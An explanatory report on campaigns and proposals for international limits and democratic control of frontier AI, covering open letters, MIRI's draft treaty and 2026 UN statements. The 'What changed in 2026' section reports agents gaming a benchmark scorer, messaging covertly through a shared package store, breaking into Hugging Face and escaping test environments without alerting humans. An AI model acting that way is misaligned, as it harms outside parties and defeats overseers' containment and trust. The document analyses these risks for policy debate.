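# Calls for International Coordination and Democratic Control of Frontier AI

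## What the calls ask for and why they are made

Since 2023 scientists, campaigners, politicians and the heads of some AI companies have called on governments to limit the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. They want states to agree on limits together, because a limit on one country or company may only give its rivals the lead. They also want the public, rather than a few companies, to decide how far and how fast the technology develops. The calls differ considerably in what they would forbid, for how long and on whose authority. Opponents dispute both the account of the problem and the proposed remedies.

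### The terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. Compute is the processing power used to train or run them, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026, the White House has also used the word for AI in general, so it can mean different things in a petition and in a government statement.

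An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Loss of control might cause only limited damage, and people might also cause an existential catastrophe using a system that obeys them perfectly.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) treats it as hypothetical, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes AI taking over meaningful parts of the work. By that looser definition, self-improvement is a matter of degree and has already begun. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's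 internal code, though writing code is not the same as designing a successor model. Self-improvement is more worrying if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Misalignment may stay hidden until a system has more freedom to act, and by then AI may be doing the work in which people would have noticed the problem.

### From racing to coordination

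The argument behind the calls has five steps, and they do not all have the same standing.

1. Companies may soon build AI that people cannot correct or stop. This is the most disputed step. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% within a decade; President Trump, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) notes, calls fears about AI a "hoax".
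2. Each developer gains by moving first. Hardly anyone disputes this. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and both compete with Chinese companies as well as with each other.
3. No single company or state can therefore stop safely alone. Many people inside the companies accept this, but it holds only for a lasting slowdown. OpenAI did pause its own model training for a time in July 2026.
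4. So limits must be shared. Here opponents part company even with some who accept everything so far: if rivals will not keep an agreement, the same premises recommend winning the race.
5. Those exposed to the risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. This does not follow from the other steps. It is a moral premise about consent, and people who accept it still disagree about whether elections, legislatures or something else should express that consent.

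Steps 2 to 4 describe a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it that. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down, and each would most like to race while the other slows, followed by both slowing, both racing, and, last, slowing alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed. An enforceable agreement is the standard solution.

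The ranking is an assumption, however, and it depends on step 1. A developer who believed that an uncontrolled system would kill everyone, including its makers, would not prefer to keep racing once a rival had stopped. That developer would slow down given good evidence that the rival had stopped, so the parties would need only assurance, not enforcement. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep when all the parties fear the technology, and hardest when one of them thinks the danger is invented.

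### Four public calls, 2023 to 2025

Later calls followed the model of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. OpenAI had said that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute, and the letter replied that this point had come. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, highlighted signatories including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,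 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari when it announced the letter. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused.

Two months later the heads of those laboratories signed a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, presented a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and AI professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not. The sentence prescribes no action, which probably explains why such a wide range of people signed it. Its more modest aim, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on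 AI Risk*, was to create common knowledge by letting experts who worried in private learn how many others did too.

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the next major call, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. Its supporters asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that parties could verify and enforce. The call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as supporters, including the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. The list has since passed 300 people and 90 organisations, and it includes the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

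The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In its examples, a rule on use could keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a principle on which the organisers say the United States and China already agree. A rule on behaviour could forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats, so its signatories have agreed that limits should exist but not on what they should be.

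A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by people who agree on little else, including former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the count had reached 134,015 by August 2026.

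Signatories disagree about what the statement asks for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He thinks it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say might cause human extinction. The disagreement depends partly on whether one expects scientists to reach consensus, since the text works as a safety standard if they could do so soon and as a ban if they never could.

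Between March 2023 and October 2025, the demand became stricter but narrower. The prohibition has no end date, so developers cannot wait it out as they could have waited out the pause, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants it lifted. But it applies only to superintelligence, while the pause would have stopped the next generation of ordinary commercial models. Both conditions for lifting the prohibition had appeared in the 2023 letter as reasons for a pause. Its signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once confident that the risks were manageable, and that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

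### What changed in 2026

Until July 2026, the calls rested mainly on forecasts. Supporters could then also cite an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to break into software through known flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some received tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a shared store of software packages and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

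The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Early press reports, including Nolan's, had instead described a theft of test answers. The Center for AI Safety observed in its summary of the reports that some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and declined to join, but none alerted a human.

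The incident partly supports step 1 of the argument. It shows that isolation and monitoring failed on a large scale at a leading company, and that agents with no instruction to attack anyone did so to pass a test. It was not a full loss of control. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and OpenAI later shut down the unreleased model involved. The inquiry was also limited. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still judged the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

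About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems. By then, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the letter, which applies step 3, the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, to countries as well as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy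 group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. This is a weaker demand than the 2023 letter made, but it comes from people who would have to live with the result.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company backed him in public. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who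 leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced models, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Some sceptics said that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. That charge fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It has more force against executives who call for a slowdown while they continue building. Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon never told the public what to do about the danger. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement, with no agreed method behind it that an outsider could check. The warnings are good evidence of what well-placed people believe, but of little else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said much the same before. This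 time the audience was far larger and had just spent a summer reading about escaped agents.

### Two demands that can come apart

Coordination between states and democratic control within them often appear in the same appeal, but a person can support either without the other. The Red Lines campaign wants scientists and diplomats to set the limits and does not require public consent. "Pacing the Frontier" also gives voters no role. Someone who thinks that only Washington and Beijing matter, and that officials bargain best in private, could support both calls.

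Other proposals do not depend on international agreement. When heads of government called for control of frontier AI at the United Nations in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded with measures that any country could adopt by itself. Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, lists licences before development and again before release, liability that extends to criminal charges against executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and exclusion from the market for companies that do not comply. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, also separates national from international action in The Boston Globe's *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026). He wants the United States and China to discuss where no one may use AI. Whatever the outcome of those talks, he also wants a US panel to advise Congress within about three months.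 Its members would come from industry, research laboratories and academia, so the general public could have little role even in national action.

Companies can also cooperate without a treaty between governments. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked rival AI companies to work together and show restraint. They said coordinated pacing was likely the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

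The demands for international coordination and democratic control can conflict. Voters may prefer to stay ahead of China, or may reject what their diplomats have signed. If a country votes to stop alone, the work continues elsewhere (step 3), and its citizens remain exposed to the danger they voted against. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in without specifying which public. The Future of Life Institute released it with a poll of Americans, but an American majority cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries, whom a loss of control would also affect.

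## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify how governments would carry it out. The most detailed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's governance team, contains fifteen draft articles for states to sign, with a commentary on each. The agreement would stop the most dangerous kinds of AI development until someone can make superintelligence safe, which the drafters think could take decades. They offer it as an illustration and describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

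### The argument for stopping

Developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies will solve this problem before they build superintelligence, because despite their best efforts they have not yet solved easier ones, such as stopping current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, sees "no technical solution in sight" (Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). In a statement on the US Senate's website, MIRI's Malo Bourgon was a little more hopeful. He thought researchers could solve alignment in principle, though it might take generations.

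An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger people far from the country that built it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has survived even though four countries outside it have them: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. But the drafters believe a superintelligence agreement could not survive even one failure, because a single system might kill everyone.

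If so, no country would gain by winning the race. Miotti writes that "no country has an interest in any actor, including itself," building a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Scher and colleagues therefore call the incentive to cheat on a treaty illusory.

That conclusion holds only if a superintelligence would probably escape control whoever built it. The drafters believe it would, but they also argue from a weaker premise. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and no other industry is allowed to take a risk that large. More people can accept this premise, but it does not show that the winner of the race would gain nothing. A government that saw a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of lasting supremacy might think the gamble monstrous but still fear that a rival would take it, and so have a real incentive to cheat.

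The drafters also explain why they reject less demanding plans. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The drafters consider it risky to wait for clearer signs of danger because a dangerous model, once trained, has to be controlled wherever people use it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring than a limit on training.

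Some researchers hope instead for a short pause in which AI itself does the alignment research. OpenAI once had a team to automate this research, and doing so remains a focus of Anthropic's alignment work. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might succeed but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". AI may become dangerous before it is capable enough to solve the alignment problem. They add that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long the work will take. Leaders could still end the agreement sooner.

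### What states would have to stop

Article I forbids states from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means. Since nobody knows how close current work is to producing it, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. The articles that follow turn these bans into limits on computation, chips and research.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It could use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although officials could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. It would separately cap further training of existing models at 10²³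 FLOP. Many of these models are free to download, so governments could not recall them, but this cap could prevent large modifications.

These limits are low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025.

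People could go on using every model that existed when the agreement took effect. The agreement would therefore freeze AI roughly where it stood on that day, and each year of delay would leave more capable models in use. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026, broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The training limits would not affect a model like that, because it has already been trained. The drafters recognise the general problem, which is one of their reasons for wanting to act early.

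States would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. The agreement measures computing capacity in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, whereas 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in about three hours. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and connect remotely.

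The drafters doubt that officials could find every cluster. Those with 10,000 chips or more are probably easy to locate, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Article V allows 120 days for all of them, but the drafters' timetable has officials still tracking clusters of 16 to 100 chips in the second year. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

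Limits on computation would not be enough, because better methods let developers train the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those or give up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought about two years' worth of such progress by itself. So Article VIII also restricts research on:

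- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of evading the limits;
- better or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them.

Members could not fund, publish or teach research that the agreement bans. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The drafters say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. The ban would also be intrusive, because states would interview researchers and track where they work. In a footnote, the drafters suggest considering whether deliberate attempts to build superintelligence should count as crimes against humanity. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced models. Such a small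 number makes the ban easier to enforce, but the burden on those people would be very heavy.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the registers, classify research and adjust the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days. Other countries could join the agreement but would not gain a vote, so a French university wanting to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, would not formally join but could declare itself bound, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

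The drafters justify this by pointing to where power over AI already lies and arguing that a small council can respond faster. But the council decides by consensus and must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The council also could not find either country in breach without that country's agreement. In practice, each would rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement requires it to use, and on its right to act alone.

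That right, in Article XII, is the most drastic part of the draft. A member with "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The member should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. It would have to explain its action publicly, stop once the threat had ended and not annex territory. The council would review the action afterwards. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise does not bind countries outside the agreement. The article also applies between members, so read literally, it would allow China to bomb an American data centre, or the United States to bomb a Chinese one, on evidence that only the attacker had assessed.

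Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way when they feel threatened, and that written rules would make the threat clearer and its misuse less likely. David Abecassis, one of the four drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive alliance, like those former enemies have formed against a common danger. The comparison works best if the members already agree on what the danger is. Otherwise, Article XII could give one nuclear power a legal argument for striking another.

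A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Two other versions of the ban

The model agreement revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts have the same limits on training and chips and the same provision for military action, and differ mainly in who makes the decisions. Their limit of 16 H100s is twice what Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in the book.

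| | Model agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Book's draft (If Anyone Builds It) |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, usually by majority |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | May proceed if a new international agency raises no objection within 30 days |
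| Short-notice inspections | Both governments must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Restricted research | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | Any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and AI research outside machine learning |
| Amendments | Consensus of the council | No member state may object |

The book's version is fairer to smaller countries, and it allows the council to inspect a great power against its wishes. But it would require the United States and China to accept majority decisions about their most valuable technology, without the veto they hold in the Security Council. The later draft drops much of that fairness to make them more likely to sign. It also narrows the research ban, which in the book could cover much ordinary work in computer science.

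ControlAI campaigns for the same result but has a simpler plan. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Members would respond to outsiders with measures such as export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, but his article does not propose military strikes. He thinks governments could enforce a ban because few companies make advanced chips and satellites can see large data centres, but he warns that cheaper methods and smaller chips could end this advantage within a few years.

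The campaign asks individual countries to begin without waiting for a treaty. The national measures in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, as well as licences for advanced development. Before running a model, companies would also have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Miotti earlier co-wrote a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, that relied mainly on a computing limit, as MIRI's does.

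ControlAI reports that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign and that it has briefed over 300 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. In Canada, several MPs and senators have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asking their government to negotiate a prohibition. These endorsements show that the idea has support beyond a small group of researchers, but they do not commit any government and come mostly from countries whose companies do not lead the field.

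### How an agreement might come about

The drafters wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version, published in July, that the political will "does not yet exist". MIRI answers that support for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public concern. Both occurred to some degree in the summer of 2026, with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July and the reaction to Coxon's resignation in September. MIRI has since said that the "global conversation on AI has begun". Later in September, Miotti's essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

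Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, so they sketch one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts to track its own chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and warn each other before major training runs.
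3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The drafters want to postpone superintelligence, but the final stage of their plan is for someone to build it. The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened, which makes them easier to support. But they would take time, and the drafters think delay makes a halt harder to enforce. By contrast, a footnote in the book's draft advises against taking smaller measures first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

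The drafters also list the drawbacks of a halt. The world would lose benefits from more advanced AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse for freedom, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They are assuming that the system would obey those people, while the main argument for a halt rests on the opposite assumption. The drafters can consistently fear both outcomes, but the more likely they think an obedient superintelligence is, the more they should expect a government to gain from building one first.

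### Banning something that does not exist yet

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intent.

MIRI says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate the computation in advance. This answers the charge of vagueness well, because a laboratory would know whether a run was legal before starting it. The limit is still hard to choose, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. Setting it too low wastes a great deal of useful technology, but setting it too high could be fatal. MIRI describes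 its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP as a "gamble", and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is also becoming less meaningful, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same computation. It was meant to keep new models below the frontier, but it might not have done so for long. The drafters expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after November 2025, and nothing restrains progress in methods until it does. At the rate they cite, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after one year what had previously taken 3×10²⁴. In December 2025, however, another post on MIRI's governance blog suggested that the computation needed to match existing capabilities might be falling 60-fold a year. At that rate, a legal run would achieve after one year what had previously taken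 6×10²⁵ FLOP, well above the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed.

A limit on training also does not cover the capability that models gain by using more computation when they answer. The drafters focused on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that ordinary use of existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That reasoning is harder to rely on now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and an agreement written today would probably need rules on use as well.

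The draft's main remedy is for officials to keep testing the models that people train legally, lower the limits if those models become too capable, and redraw the boundaries of restricted research. The research ban should also slow the progress that weakens the limits. Scher and colleagues still concede that advances in AI could undermine the agreement, especially if a different approach turned out to need much less computation. They wrote in the November 2025 abstract that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and they kept those words in the July 2026 version. The claim was harder to defend the second time, after eight more months of progress in AI.

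ControlAI's plan bans dangerous abilities instead of limiting computing power, which is closer to what people fear. But if nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities, companies may be unable to give the proof that the plan requires before they run the model. Strictly applied, the rule would then stop far more than superintelligence. It might also cover models that companies already sell, depending on how governments defined hacking and automated research.

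### Who may end the halt

The fifteen articles contain no clause that says when the halt is over. The agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. In their report Scher and colleagues suggest what leaders might require before lifting it:

- an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- established agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence;
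- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

They leave the details open, including whose agreement would count. This is defensible, because people who have studied the problem for another decade will be better placed to set the conditions. But if the conditions are vague, the outcome depends on who gets to vote.

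Under the model agreement, the halt could be changed only if both governments on the council, the United States and China, agreed. Commercial pressure in one country would therefore not be enough to end it. But if the two governments decided together to build a superintelligence, no other member could stop them, although all would share the danger. Citizens would have no direct say either, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition it proposes.

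Under the book's draft, any member state could block an amendment, so one government might prolong the ban indefinitely. But a majority of the council could raise the training limits without amending the treaty, which would let laboratories move closer to superintelligence while it remained formally illegal. The model agreement also allows officials to change the limits without an amendment, although either government could veto the change.

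Even if the right people decided when to end a halt, they might lack the evidence they needed. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a rival plan in which companies in several countries would keep moving towards superintelligence under a verified slowdown, perhaps for a decade. Supporters of a slowdown object that there is no good way to end a halt, because researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them. The treaty's drafters can reply that existing models would remain available for study and that officials could permit larger runs for safety evaluations. This answers only part of the objection, because some dangers may appear only in systems far beyond today's. If so, a perfect record with weaker models would not prove that the control methods work on stronger ones, and someone would eventually have to risk testing them there.

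Leaders might also end the halt for a reason unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues foresee that a government might suspect a secret project elsewhere and have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence itself.

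## The case for common standards and a slower pace

Other supporters of international limits would let companies keep developing frontier AI under rules that governments share. They include leaders and ministers from 20 countries, the UN Secretary-General, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Between them, they call for independent tests of new models, prompt reports of serious incidents, and agreed danger levels at which governments would meet. Some also want companies to slow down when safety work falls behind.

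### Why start with standards

Governments could agree on standards without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A treaty to halt superintelligence appeals mainly to those who take the risk of losing control of it very seriously, but even a government worried mostly about hackers or terrorists has reason to want outsiders to test new models and to hear about accidents quickly. Developers already test their models before release, and several governments run institutes that do the same, so an agreement would mainly have to make the tests comparable and independent.

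Stronger limits later would require the same institutions. Officials cannot enforce a limit on a dangerous capability until someone can measure that capability, and rivals who have exchanged test results for a few years may accept inspectors more readily. MIRI's plan for a halt also begins with small steps like these.

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that "the bar for cooperation need not be high." He thinks a shared fear may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. He supports the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, a light framework in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the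 international chemical weapons watchdog, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

It may be a mistake, though, for Greminger's compact to start by defining extreme risks, because governments disagree about what counts as one. A US president who calls the fears a hoax is unlikely to sign such a definition. He might more readily accept a rule that companies report break-ins by their own AI agents.

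### What 22 leaders asked for in September

On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened its annual meeting of leaders, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement led by Finland and Norway. It is a declaration, meaning a political statement that does not bind its signatories in law. The signatories insist that AI must remain under human direction and control, and they make three requests:

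- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
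- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which an agreed duty or limit begins to apply.

It is odd to address this request to companies, which can adopt a test but cannot make testing mandatory. Only a government can do that, and the signatories do not promise to pass such a law themselves.

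Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during a test of an unreleased model. The signatories mention AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" as a reason to act, but their main remedy applies at the point of release. To prevent a repeat, evaluators would also have to examine how companies contain their models during training and testing.

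Shared incident reports are better suited to the July case. A good reporting channel could help a company in OpenAI's position learn sooner that its own agents are responsible. Anthropic disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, which suggests but doesn't prove that one company's report can prompt others to check their own records.

The Finnish list names 22 people who signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ because the call stayed open to others. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day after launch. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

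Some of the absent countries were not opposed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and France led its own declaration in November. Still, without the United States and China, the signatories could set conditions on the models companies sold them but had little say over how companies built the most advanced ones.

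### What the company leaders meant by pacing

Two days after the call, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. All three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to the summary accompanying Aguirre's statement. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman also wanted secure channels for governments and companies to share reports of safety incidents.

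BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described a council meeting held while the United States and China were divided over whether AI needs global guardrails at all. Altman told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people must shape them. He recalled that competing countries had cooperated before over a powerful new technology. Amodei said that AI could endanger humanity if managed badly. Yoshua Bengio also spoke, calling the dangers "real and imminent".

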